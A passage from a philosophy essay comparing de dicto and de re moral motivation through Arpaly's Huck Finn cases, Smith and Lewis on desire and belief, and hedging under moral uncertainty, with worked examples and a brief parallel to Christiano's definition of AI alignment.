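Sometimes a person's moral beliefs already conflict with what she cares about, so an observer can see which she acts on without anyone having to change her beliefs. Arpaly uses the term "Huck Finn case" for any case in which someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right while believing it wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he believes, as his society does, that helping a slave escape is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has gradually discovered Jim's humanity, and when people come searching for Jim, Huck finds he can't give him up. She allows that others may read the novel differently, but someone could certainly have those motives.

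If Diana shared Huck's beliefs, she would turn Jim in, whereas Deirdre would help him whatever she believed. Huck's motives are more mixed. Readers often think he is telling himself to turn Jim in at almost the same moment as he helps him, which suggests that he has some desire to do what is right but that his concern for Jim is stronger.

In Arpaly's other example, Ted acts against his moral beliefs without any such struggle. Ted says he doesn't care much about morality, since he drinks, gambles, smokes, has sex and doesn't even mind that his brother is gay. When asked what he does care about, he says he wants people not to be miserable and his friends to be happy, and he wants to leave others to live as they like. He sees that his friend Clarissa is having a crisis. He knows her well, and judges correctly that a drink with him would help her relax and talk about it. He buys two drinks,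 although he thinks drinking alcohol is immoral. If Diana had Ted's views about alcohol, she would have had to comfort Clarissa some other way.

Arpaly thinks that many people act against their convictions in this relaxed way. Many people think they should go to the gym but hardly ever go. In Mormon slang, a "Jack Mormon" is someone who believes the church's teachings, including its rules, but doesn't live by them. Arpaly suggests that many value systems have such people, and that some of them behave better than their principles, such as admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, who nevertheless love their neighbours.

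Conduct of this sort shows that the agent did not act from a desire to do what is right, but it does not show what the motive was. Huck might have helped Jim because he wanted company on the river, and Ted might have wanted a drink. These would not be Huck Finn cases, since Arpaly's definition requires the agent to act for the reasons that make the act right. Weakness of will could also produce some of the same behaviour. The agent's other choices would help identify the motive. If Ted buys the drinks only when they would do his friends good, and suggests a walk when a walk would be better, his concern for his friends is the likelier explanation.

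The reverse case avoids one of the risks of persuasion, because no teacher has influenced Ted's feelings. But the observer has to establish that Ted believes drinking is wrong, and some philosophers deny that he believes this.

### Whether Huck and Ted have moral beliefs

According to the objection, someone who treats promiscuous sex as a standard example of immorality does not mean by "morality" what the rest of us mean. Ted may be talking about respectability, or about the code he grew up with. If so, he has no moral belief against buying the drinks, Diana could buy them too, and the case would not distinguish the two motives.

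Arpaly answers that this standard would exclude far too many people, including some famous moral philosophers. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair or to lie to a murderer looking for his victim, and he thought women should obey their husbands. Yet nobody concludes that Kant was writing about something other than morality. In Arpaly's view, people can hold very different beliefs about morality and still be thinking about the same thing, just as Newton and Einstein had very different theories of gravity.

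She also argues from disagreement. Abolitionists and slave owners who argued about slavery plainly disagreed about the same question. If slave owners had meant something different by "morality", the abolitionists would have been talking past them.

Other critics accept that such people are talking about morality but say that they are not competent to hold moral beliefs. Arpaly asks what evidence there could be for this, apart from the falsity of the beliefs. Half a population does not suddenly develop a neurological disorder when a terrible moral view becomes popular. A capable person can also go through life with a false view that no one around him questions. She explains Kant's belief that masturbation is a grave wrong in this way, since his parents, his teachers and everyone else he knew shared it.

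These replies seem to show that a belief can be badly mistaken and still be a moral belief, but not that everyone who calls something wrong has a moral belief about it. People also say they are being "bad" when they take a second slice of cake. To tell whether a real Ted had a moral belief about drinking, it would help to know whether he criticises other people for drinking, or would feel he had something to answer for if his own drinking came to light. This test would work even if his opinions about alcohol were as odd as Kant's about hair.

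### Two parallels in writing on AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines an AI as aligned with its user if it is trying to do what the user wants, and he means this de dicto. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes the user likes them is still aligned. If it learns that the user prefers oranges, it should buy oranges, whereas an assistant with the fixed aim of supplying apples would keep buying apples. The first assistant's belief about what the user wants plays the role that an underived moral belief plays for Diana, so correcting that belief would make the two assistants act differently. Learning that a cheaper shop sells the same apples would not, because both assistants might then shop there.

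The other parallel concerns people in a world with advanced AI. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to pursue the good de dicto. In their example, Alice might want to help the poor, fight racism or support a friend. If she would go on doing so after learning that something else was best, her motive is de re. "Learning" has to mean a change in an underived belief here, since someone who cared only about the poor would also change charities if she found one that helped them more.

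Superintelligent advisers might help people work out what is good, but this would change what people did only if their motives followed their revised beliefs. The Forethought essay gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would want to spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance, but it isn't obvious that you would act on that conclusion now. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject such reflection as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find the person they would become undesirably alien. They cite no experiment for this. They also think that neither internalism nor externalism would guarantee a change in conduct. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, as internalists hold,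 people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests. If they don't, people may accept those facts and carry on as before.

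## Agents whose specific values follow their moral beliefs

Arpaly's test separates Diana from Deirdre because Deirdre's values stay the same when her moral beliefs change. A third woman, Rosa, is a "responsive de re agent". Like Deirdre, she cares about honesty and her friends for their own sake, but she acquires new underived values when she changes her mind about what matters. Before the teacher's lesson, all three women give honesty a weight of 3 and their friend's welfare a weight of 2. Once the teacher persuades Rosa that welfare deserves a weight of 4, she comes to care about her friend's welfare twice as much. The truth now scores −1 for her and the compliment 1, so she lies, as Diana does.

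Suppose a stranger initially thinks the woman is equally likely to be Diana, Deirdre or Rosa. If each picks her top-scoring option 95% of the time, then after the woman lies once following the lesson, she is less than 3% likely to be Deirdre and about 49% likely to be each of the others. Further lies will not change the odds between Diana and Rosa.

If Smith is right that a rational person's moral judgements themselves give her new underived desires, then every rational person without a de dicto motive would, like Rosa, pass Arpaly's test as if she had one.

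### How a belief could produce a value

Smith argues that rationality requires the new desire. In *The Moral Problem*, he holds that to judge something desirable is roughly to believe that everyone would want it if their beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism. Someone who believes this about helping the poor but doesn't want to help them lacks a desire she believes she would have if she were fully rational. A rational person in this position acquires the desire. Smith has since concluded that the book gave the wrong account of what makes desires that aren't derived from other desires open to criticism, and he now tries to base a better account on what it is to be an agent.

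A desire that comes from a belief is, in one sense, derived from it. Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, therefore asks what "derivative" must mean for Smith's contrast to work. If a desire were derivative whenever it rested on any other mental state, even the moral desires of Smith's good person would be derivative, because they rest on her moral beliefs. A desire also isn't derivative just because another desire helped to produce it. Larry may have fallen in love with his wife because he was attracted to chess players, but his wish to help her now does not rest on a fondness for chess. Similarly, Rosa's concern for her friend could be underived even if a desire to do what is right once helped to produce it.

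In Lillehammer's externalist alternative, the moral belief simply causes the desire. He compares this with other ways people come to care about something directly. A mercenary may start to care about other people's suffering after seeing the horrors of war, and a school may teach a child to love her country. Reflection can work similarly, though Lillehammer thinks it sometimes fails.

Smith would ask why good people's specific values follow their moral beliefs so reliably. Tenenbaum says it would be an incredible coincidence if a moral person's new beliefs always brought the matching underived desires. Lillehammer answers with a weaker requirement than Smith's, on which someone who judges an act right and has a real reason to do it is irrational if the judgement doesn't motivate her. Good people have such reasons, so their motives reliably follow their judgements. But someone who became convinced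 that morality requires drowning disabled babies might have no reason to do so, and could rationally remain unmotivated.

If Lillehammer is right, a responsive agent could follow a lesson about the importance of welfare and ignore a monstrous one, while Diana would follow both. An agent who met Smith's requirement would also acquire some motive to act on the monstrous belief. How Rosa differs from Diana therefore depends on which account fits Rosa.

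### Wanting to want what is right

James Dreier proposed a third mechanism, which Zhang (2021) sets out in detail in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*. Dreier starts from the idea of a maieutic end, which one achieves by acquiring other ends. For example, someone who wants a rewarding career may take up medicine and so acquire the aims of relieving patients' suffering and saving their lives. Dreier thinks that most ordinary people similarly have a second-order desire, namely a desire to desire to do what they judge right. When such a person judges a new act right, the second-order desire produces a first-order desire to do it.

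His example is David, who comes to judge that it is right to stop using chimps in medical research. David's second-order desire gives him a desire to stop. Once formed, this new desire can motivate him on its own and can produce further desires, such as to find substitutes for the chimps or to persuade colleagues to stop using them.

The second-order desire has rightness in its content, so an internalist might suspect that it is Smith's de dicto desire in another form. Dreier replies that its causal role is small, because it creates the first-order desire but doesn't have to maintain it. David's new desire to stop using chimps isn't conditional on stopping being right. Dreier also thinks that nobody should object to having the second-order desire. We expect a good person who is unsure what makes acts right to hope that those features will move her once she discovers them.

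Zhang grants that this avoids fetishism, but argues that the model collapses into internalism. Zhang uses Smith's account of full rationality, which requires a person to have no false beliefs, to have all the relevant true ones, to be free of physical and psychological disturbances, and to have a "systematically justifiable" set of desires. Her desires are systematically justifiable when they fit together and support one another. Suppose someone wants to take the bus to work, the train to nearby cities and a plane when going abroad. These desires look unconnected until we add a general desire to travel by the cheapest and most convenient means, which explains and justifies all three.

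Zhang thinks that Dreier's second-order desire, the desire to want what one judges right, similarly unifies a person's moral desires, such as her desires to treat her friends well, keep her promises and avoid hurting people. Rationality would then require her to have this second-order desire and the first-order desires that satisfy it. A rational person would therefore necessarily have some motivation to do what she judges right, which is internalism.

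An externalist could reply, using an example from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, that someone who wants coffee ice cream does not become more rational by also acquiring a general desire for ice cream. Zhang answers that the coherence of the desires matters, not how many of them are satisfied. A general desire to eat what one enjoys would explain the choice of coffee, which might otherwise seem arbitrary.

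This answer may be enough for ice cream, but the argument has a gap when applied to morality. It assumes a person who already has several moral desires, which the second-order desire would unify. An amoralist has none, so the demand for unity gives him no obvious reason to acquire the second-order desire. Even a person with many moral desires might unify them in another way, such as through a general concern that people's lives go well. An externalist can therefore accept that coherence matters and still deny that every rational person must have Dreier's second-order desire.

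For someone watching Rosa, not much turns on this dispute, because on either view her conduct changes when her values follow her beliefs.

### A value that arrives late or stays too long

Real people's values may lag behind their beliefs. Suppose that after the lesson Rosa's concern for her friend's welfare rises by a quarter of a unit each week, from 2 to 4 over eight weeks. She tells the truth as long as that concern is below 3, so she starts to lie only after four weeks. Diana lies the day after the lesson, because her desire to do what is right was already at full strength and only her belief had to change.

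A value could also persist after the agent gives up the belief that produced it. Suppose the teacher returns after eight weeks, admits that the argument was mistaken, and persuades everyone that welfare deserves a weight of 2 after all. Diana goes back to telling the truth at once. If Rosa's concern fades as slowly as it grew, she keeps giving compliments for another four weeks, although she now thinks this is wrong. In the table, "slow Rosa" is the Rosa just described, and "ideal Rosa" is a version of her whose values follow her beliefs immediately.

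| When | Weight all believe welfare deserves | Diana | Deirdre | Slow Rosa | Ideal Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the lesson | 2 | Truth | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Day after the lesson | 4 | Lie | Truth | Truth | Lie |
| Eight weeks later | 4 | Lie | Truth | Lie | Lie |
| Day after the retraction | 2 | Truth | Truth | Lie | Truth |

The women hold the same moral beliefs on the last day as on the first, but Slow Rosa acts differently on those two days. Her conduct therefore depends on her past beliefs as well as her current ones, while Diana's depends only on her current beliefs. An observer who asked about the singing only eight weeks after the lesson would miss this difference.

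The signs are less useful if Rosa also has some desire to do what is right. Lillehammer's convert to a demanding morality may act from such a desire at first, and Lillehammer adds that it might be admirable if the convert eventually came to care directly about what he now thinks right. The convert's conduct would change on the first day and then stay the same while his motive changed. If Rosa's desire to do what is right had a strength above 1, she would lie the day after the lesson and tell the truth the day after the retraction, so neither sign would appear.

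Dreier's model seems to predict that if David's desire to stop using chimps does not depend on his thinking it right to stop, the desire might survive a later change of mind. Dreier could extend the second-order desire so that David also wants to lose any moral desire he no longer endorses. But if this second-order desire removed the old value every time his judgement changed, it would keep regulating what he wants, and David would behave as if he wanted to stop only as long as stopping was right. It is hard to see how David's desires could reliably match his moral judgements if the second-order desire mattered only at the start.

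### Why ideal agents still choose alike

Smith's requirement guarantees that a rational person has some motive to do what she judges right. It does not determine how strong that motive is or what happens to her old values, so it is not enough on its own to make Rosa match Diana. Other parts of Smith's view address both questions. He claims that rational motivation varies with importance, and Zhang reports that on Smith's account a disposition towards coherence can destroy desires that no longer fit.

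An ideal responsive agent therefore acquires each new value as soon as she forms the belief, gives it a strength in proportion to the importance she sees in it, and loses it as soon as she abandons the belief. Let wᵢ(t) be the weight that feature i has in the theory Diana and Rosa both accept at time t, and let vᵢ(t) be the weight that Rosa herself gives it. For an ideal Rosa with the same moral conscientiousness k as Diana,

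vᵢ(t) = k × wᵢ(t) for every feature i and every time t

This condition made Diana and the matching Deirdre score every option alike. Deirdre met it only until the lesson, but ideal Rosa meets it at every moment, even after lessons and retractions. If Rosa and Diana also have the same other desires and the same beliefs about the facts, they will choose alike from every menu, however often they change their minds.

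Diana and Rosa also make the same choices about their own future. Suppose both are certain that welfare deserves a weight of 2, but expect the teacher's clever argument to persuade them otherwise. Diana would expect to act wrongly after hearing the argument, and Rosa would expect to act against what she now cares about. Both would give up the same amount to avoid hearing it. Doubts about which theory is true would complicate this choice and need separate treatment.

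A change of belief can therefore lead Diana and a responsive agent to act differently only if the responsive agent falls short of the ideal. The more rational Smith's good person is, the less her conduct can show that she lacks the de dicto motive.

### Lewis's limit on desires that match beliefs

One might doubt that anyone could keep her desires so closely in line with her beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel that one precise version of such a match is impossible. He was defending the Humean view, named after David Hume, that only desires motivate us and beliefs just guide us in serving them. The opposing view is that believing something good necessarily brings a desire for it.

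In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out that the thesis Lewis attacked concerns what rationality requires, so even a Humean could accept it. Smith, a Humean about motivation, allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together even though they are distinct states. Lewis's argument therefore bears on agents like Rosa.

Let C(A) be a person's credence that A is true, and V(A) the strength of her desire that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis writes A° ("A-halo") for the proposition that A is good, and for simplicity ignores degrees of goodness. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every proposition A, and whatever credences a rational person has,

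V(A) = C(A°)

Lewis adds an assumption that philosophers now call invariance, according to which learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. If Rosa wants her friend to join a choir and then hears that the friend has joined, she should find this as desirable as she did before. Writing V′ for her desires after she learns A, we have

V′(A) = V(A) = C(A°)

But the thesis must still hold after she learns A, when her credence that A is good has become C(A°|A), her earlier credence in A° on the supposition that A is true. So

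V′(A) = C(A°|A)

and therefore

C(A°|A) = C(A°)

A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent, so learning that A is true never changes the probability that A is good. This must hold whatever else the person learns, but Lewis shows that some new information would make the two dependent.

To see why, suppose Rosa is unsure whether her friend has joined the choir and whether it would be good if she had. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely. Then a reliable acquaintance tells her, "Either she has joined or it would be good if she had." This rules out the combination in which her friend hasn't joined and it wouldn't be good if she had. Under the standard Bayesian rule for updating credences, Rosa's credence in each of the other three rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

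| Possibility | Credence at first | Credence after the news |
|---|---|---|
| She has joined, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She has joined, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She has not joined, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She has not joined, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, Rosa's credence that joining is good is 1/2, both unconditionally and on the supposition that her friend has joined. The news raises her unconditional credence to 2/3 but leaves the conditional one at 1/2, so independence no longer holds. The thesis now requires her desire that her friend has joined to have strength 2/3. If she then learns that her friend has joined, the thesis requires a strength of 1/2, but invariance requires it to stay at 2/3.

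The same thing happens whenever A and A° start out independent with credences strictly between 0 and 1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between the two credences can be large and can open in either direction, so requiring only an approximate match doesn't help.

In the singing example, Diana and Rosa are certain of their theory and know what each option would do. Their credence that a given option is good is therefore 0 or 1, and independence holds trivially. Lewis's argument is a problem for a responsive agent who is unsure what is good. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot overturn certainty, so his framework does not cover a lesson that takes someone from certainty in one theory to certainty in another.

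### Ways of escaping the argument

Hájek and Pettit notice that Lewis keeps the proposition A° fixed while the person's credences change. They suggest that "good" may work more like "here", which picks out different places depending on who is speaking. If "joining is good" means that the speaker approves of joining, the proposition it expresses can change with her state of mind. The match could then survive, because her desire would be matched to a new proposition. They find a similar loophole in theories of right action. If the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own credences, then what it means for an act to be right for her changes whenever those credences do.

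Lewis had foreseen this proposal and thought it too easy, because we can nearly always find some proposition whose probability equals the strength of a desire, but nothing would entitle us to call it the proposition that A is objectively good. The proposal also raises a worry about disagreement. If I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we may both be telling the truth. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they are similarly minded can treat such a difference as a sign that something has gone wrong with one of them, and so still have something to discuss. They find this reply more convincing for rightness, where different credences may show that somebody lacks relevant information. But even for rightness, the proposal makes Rosa's moral beliefs partly about her own state of mind, and many people who change their moral views would not recognise that description.

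*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) offers a reply that does not require "good" to change its meaning. It divides each possible world into a non-evaluative part, which contains the physical facts, and an evaluative part, which contains the truths about what is good. Suppose a person's credence in each combination of the two parts is her credence in one multiplied by her credence in the other. Then learning a purely non-evaluative fact cannot change her purely evaluative beliefs, and the reverse also holds. So if A is purely non-evaluative and A° is purely evaluative, they stay independent when she learns further facts of either kind. The acquaintance's news disrupted this independence because it mixed a fact about the choir with a claim about what would be good.

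This suits the belief-change test well, because a good version of the test changes only an underived moral belief and leaves the facts alone. But it doesn't cover everything Rosa might want. Whether joining the choir is good for her friend may depend on whether the other singers are kind, so "joining is good" is not purely evaluative. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible for states of affairs described in full non-evaluative detail.

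They would give up invariance where facts and values are correlated. Their example concerns how much each decathlon event should count towards being a good athlete. Someone who sprints poorly but jumps well may prefer the high jump to count for more, but if she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may prefer the opposite. Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance altogether, because it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory that Lewis used. However, they also reject the simple desire-as-belief thesis, because it allows only two levels of goodness.

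Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, finds a different mistake. He argues that if the thesis is true, a person's credence in A° must equal her credence that something good obtains given A. That credence already supposes A, so learning A cannot change it, and independence never fails. Lewis could answer with his earlier argument that no proposition's probability can always equal a conditional probability in this way, but that argument is also controversial. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* offers two other ways out. One is to use causal decision theory, which weighs what an act would bring about. The other is to hold that Lewis's refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents, though this does little to help Rosa if she is ideal.

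### Why a fixed desire for goodness is not the target

Lewis's argument does not touch an agent like Diana. Suppose she has one fixed desire, for the proposition G that something good happens. It has value 1 for her if G is true and 0 if it is false. Decision theory takes the value of A to be the average of the values of the ways in which A might come true, weighted by their probabilities given A. So

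V(A) = 1 × C(G|A) + 0 × C(not-G|A) = C(G|A)

Learning A does not change C(G|A), because it is already conditional on A. If the choir is the only good thing at stake, Diana's desire for her friend to have joined has a strength of 1/2 before and after the acquaintance's news, and it stays at 1/2 when she learns that her friend has joined.

Lewis called the view that every rational person must have such a desire "Desire by Necessity". Campbell reports that Lewis thought this view comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it. Diana only needs to have the desire, whether or not rationality requires it, and she can desire rightness instead of the goodness used in the formula.

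Lewis's argument threatens only Rosa's kind of match, but it doesn't provide a way to tell her from Diana, because Rosa can also set the strength of each of her desires to C(G|A) without deriving those desires from a desire for G. If goodness comes in degrees, she would want each thing in proportion to how good she expects it to be. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this description of rational desire, and that it is consistent with decision theory. If Rosa's desires take this form, they match Diana's even when both women are unsure what is good.

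*A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) proves that the formula can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Unless one of those conditions should be rejected, the result is equally a problem for Diana and Rosa, because both agents' desires follow the formula.

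## Choices made under moral uncertainty

The teacher's lessons took Diana, Deirdre and Rosa from certainty in one moral theory to certainty in another. Most people are never that sure. Some hedge, meaning they let their moral doubts affect what they do, for example by giving up meat in case eating it is wrong. Someone who hedges seems to be guarding against doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. If nothing but a desire for rightness as such could explain hedging, an observer could detect that desire without anyone changing their moral beliefs.

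### Martha's steak

The philosopher Brian Weatherson considers the case of Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu and prefers steak. She thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. In the example it is in fact permissible, so she need not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she doesn't. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* quotes Weatherson as saying that, to refuse the steak, "she has to care about morality as such." Like Smith, he thinks this is a bad way to be motivated.

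Weatherson contrasts Martha with Carla, who is baking a cake and thinks one of her ingredients is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. He agrees that Carla should not take the risk. Martha seems to him more like Bob, who is fairly confident that visiting an art gallery would do him no good, but gives a little credence to a theory on which appreciating art is part of a good life. Bob's only possible motive for visiting the gallery is concern for his well-being as such, which Weatherson finds unnatural. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson still rejects the idea that we should treat moral uncertainty just like uncertainty about facts.

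Andrew Sepielli's *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* replies that Martha may be moved by the cow's interests. Weatherson treats valuing something as all or nothing, but Martha can have some credence that the cow's interests matter and therefore some concern for the cow, though less than if she were certain. Her motivation is no harder to understand than that of someone who drives to a shop because it might be open.

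Suppose Martha's credence that the cow's interests matter is 0.1. If they do, eating the steak has a choiceworthiness of −100, and if they don't, it has a choiceworthiness of 0. The steak's extra pleasure is worth 5 points to her, and the tofu scores 0 either way. If she has Diana's motive, with a k of 1, the steak scores 0.1 × (−100) + 5 = −5, so she refuses it. If she instead cares about the cow a tenth as much as she would if she were certain it mattered, the steak also scores −10 + 5 = −5. Concern exactly proportional to credence is only the simplest case. Sepielli expects people who dislike moral risk to be moved differently from people who are neutral about it, even with the same credences.

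Martha would eat the steak with either motive if the pleasure were worth 15 points. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a choice that avoids this complication, because Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but thinks that it might. Even a faint desire for rightness or a faint concern for the geese would lead her to choose the risotto. A fixed de re agent who cared nothing for geese would have no preference. Choosing the risotto can therefore show that Jane has one of these motives, but not which one.

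Asking Martha might not help either. Sepielli thinks she would probably say that if the cow's interests turned out to matter, she would be doing something very wrong by eating it. This sounds like a de dicto motive, but Sepielli argues that if she simply cited the cow's interests, listeners would assume she fully believed they mattered, and she would have to defend a stronger claim than she accepts. Her mention of wrongness may therefore reflect her confidence more than her motive.

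Sepielli adds that the agent could be moved by something more specific than wrongness, such as the thought that killing the cow might be tantamount to murder. Weatherson accepts that such motives need not be fetishistic, but he thinks other considerations can easily outweigh some of these risks, such as the risk of showing a minor vice. Sepielli answers that a risk of something like murder is much harder to outweigh.

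Hedging might also be a sign of a de dicto motive that operates only when someone is in doubt. Sepielli describes a person who acts out of direct concern for other people's welfare when she is confident that it matters, and aims at what is right only when she is unsure. He finds this pattern attractive. She has both motives, so she would not be a de dicto agent.

Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, concedes more to Weatherson by accepting that hedging usually requires a de dicto motive. A person who doesn't know what she owes to animals, for example, may be unable to describe her aim more precisely than "acting permissibly". Hicks defends hedging by arguing that moral uncertainty is an obstacle to acting well, and that such obstacles give us moral reasons. If a corrupt representative stands in the way of just laws, voters have a reason to remove him or, if they can't, to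 lobby in some other way. Similarly, a person with moral doubts has a reason to resolve them or, if she can't, to choose an option that is more likely to be permissible. Someone who hedges for this reason is responding to a moral reason, so her motive need not be fetishistic.

Hicks also points out that someone may adopt the aim of acting permissibly because she already cares about animals. Her concern for them and her desire to act permissibly then both give her reason to refuse meat, so an observer could not tell from her refusal how strong each one is.

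Direct concern is harder to find in another of Hicks's characters, Anthony, who is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun. He understands what this would involve and says that he just wants to do the right thing. Hicks thinks the problem is Anthony's concept of rightness, which seems to have no constraints, and not his wish to do what is right. Fatima also says she just wants to do the right thing when she is deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism, but nobody would find that disturbing, because she already knows clear examples of right and wrong acts.

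### A lottery winner's gift

To predict what Diana would do when she is unsure, we need a rule for combining the theories she thinks might be true. The usual proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the option's scores under the different theories, weighted by her credence in each:

EC(a) = P(T₁) × C₁(a) + P(T₂) × C₂(a) + … + P(Tₙ) × Cₙ(a)

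Here P(T₁) is her credence in theory T₁, and C₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule for cases in which the theories' scores are comparable. They argue that we should handle moral uncertainty as we handle other kinds of uncertainty, and expected utility theory already uses this sort of average for uncertainty about facts.

Makins illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who wants to give away much of the money. Her credence is 0.4 in an impartial theory that strongly favours giving to an effective malaria charity, and 0.6 in a theory that gives extra weight to close relatives and slightly favours giving to her family.

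| Gift | Impartial theory (credence 0.4) | Family theory (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Diana gives to the charity because much more is at stake under the impartial theory, although she thinks the family theory is more likely to be true. Suppose Deirdre has the same credences, but her fixed concerns match the family theory. She scores giving to her family at 60 and giving to the charity at 40, so she gives to her family.

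Suppose Rosa is the sort of agent Sepielli describes, and her concern for each gift matches her credence that the features favouring it matter. Her desire to help through the charity has a strength of 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and her desire to help her family has a strength of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, so she gives to the charity, as Diana does. A gift to the charity is therefore evidence that the giver is not this Deirdre, but it does not show whether the giver is Rosa or Diana.

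MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the charge of fetishism. They think that a morally conscientious person cares both about rightness and about the features she thinks may make acts right, and that her concern for those features tracks her concern for rightness. Both concerns then lead her to prefer the same option, whatever her credences. This claim is about fully conscientious people, and an ordinary person's two concerns may be less closely linked.

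A Deirdre whose fixed concerns happened to have strengths of 424 and 40 would also give to the charity. An observer could tell her apart from Diana and Rosa by changing the winner's credences. If the winner's credence in the impartial theory fell to 0.01, the charity would score 49.6 and the family 59.5, so Diana and Rosa would switch to the family, but this Deirdre would still give to the charity. This is Arpaly's test, except that it requires only a change in confidence, not a complete change of mind.

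Giving to her family would not prove that Diana lacked a de dicto motive, a desire to do what is right as such, since she might handle her uncertainty differently. Some philosophers think that people should follow the moral theory they think is most likely to be true. If Diana did this, she would give to her family.

Diana's choice also depends on how the two theories' scores compare. Makins explains that even if a theory determines how differences in choiceworthiness compare with one another, it doesn't fix the size of its units. Multiplying all the family theory's scores by 50 would change nothing the theory implies by itself. But the charity would then have an expected choiceworthiness of 1600 and the family 1804, so Diana would give to her family. An observer who assumed the original scale might mistake her for Deirdre.

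An agent sometimes hedges by choosing an option she is certain is not right. In one case in *Moral Uncertainty*, a doctor called Susan has a single dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Susan gives it all to Anne, Anne survives with 50 units of welfare and Charlotte dies. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte survives with 100 units and Anne dies. If she splits the dose, each survives with 49. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare.

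The right act is to give the whole dose to Anne if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and to Charlotte if it counts fully. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong in both cases, but its expected choiceworthiness is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, while the other options each score 50. Graded Diana therefore splits the dose, as does Rosa, who cares about Charlotte half as much as about Anne. All-or-nothing Diana, who only wants to perform the right act, would never split it, because splitting would certainly frustrate that desire. Hedging in this case is evidence against the most literal form of de dicto desire.

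### What the truth is worth

Suppose someone offers to tell the lottery winner, before she gives any money away, which of the two theories is true. According to MacAskill and colleagues, a conscientious person should value this information at the expected choiceworthiness of her decision with it minus that of her decision without it. The information is worth something only if it might change what she does.

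The comparison below applies their method to Makins's lottery winner to see whether the motives differ. It is an illustration and does not come from either work.

If Diana learns the truth, she will give to the charity if the impartial theory is true and to her family if the family theory is true. She therefore expects

0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 60 = 436

Without knowing which theory is true, she expects 424 points, and learning the truth would raise that by 12. The increase comes entirely from the 60% chance that the family theory is true, in which case she would redirect the money and gain 20 points.

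Rosa knows that her concerns will follow whatever she learns. If she learns that the family theory is true, she will come to care more about helping her family and will give them the money. Suppose she judges that prospect by the blend of desires she has now, in which the gift to her family has a strength of only 40. She then expects

0.4 × 424 + 0.6 × 40 = 193.6

This is 230.4 points less than the 424 she expects if she gives to the charity straight away, so she would give up as much as 230.4 points to avoid finding out.

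| Agent | Expects without the truth | Expects with the truth | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana | 424 | 436 | Gives up to 12 points to learn it |
| Deirdre, who favours her family | 60 | 60 | Gives nothing to learn it or avoid it |
| Rosa, judging by her present desires | 424 | 193.6 | Gives up to 230.4 points to avoid it |

The difference does not depend on these numbers. Whichever theory is true, the option Diana would choose after learning the truth is at least as good, according to that theory, as the one she would choose in ignorance, so she can't expect to lose by learning it. Rosa already prefers one gift, so giving anything else would be a loss by her present desires.

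The contrast also appears in an example from MacAskill and colleagues, in which the leader of a foundation has $10 million to spend. She can fund a malaria charity, which would provide the equivalent of 100,000 years of healthy human life at $100 for each year, or campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99% certain that the campaigns are worth nothing. If she is wrong, they are worth as much as 3.8 million years of healthy life, so their expected value is 38,000 years. Perfect information would give her a 1% chance of switching to the campaigns and doing 3.7 million years more good, so it is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the charity's price.

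A leader who judged by her current mix of desires would expect 0.99 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 38,000 = 99,380 years if she learned the truth. She would expect 620 more years from giving to the malaria charity at once, so she would pay up to $62,000 to avoid learning the truth.

MacAskill and colleagues say that philanthropists almost never spend money on moral information, but this doesn't show that few of them care about rightness. A donor who cares about it may think that nobody sells reliable moral information, or may refuse to hear an argument for reasons such as fear of feeling guilty.

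Rosa need not judge the offer by her present blend of desires, though. Makins thinks that people who are morally uncertain should start from their "suppositional desires". He writes d(a|T) for how much someone would want option a, supposing that theory T were true, and replaces expected choiceworthiness with

ED(a) = d(a|T₁) × P(T₁) + d(a|T₂) × P(T₂) + … + d(a|Tₙ) × P(Tₙ)

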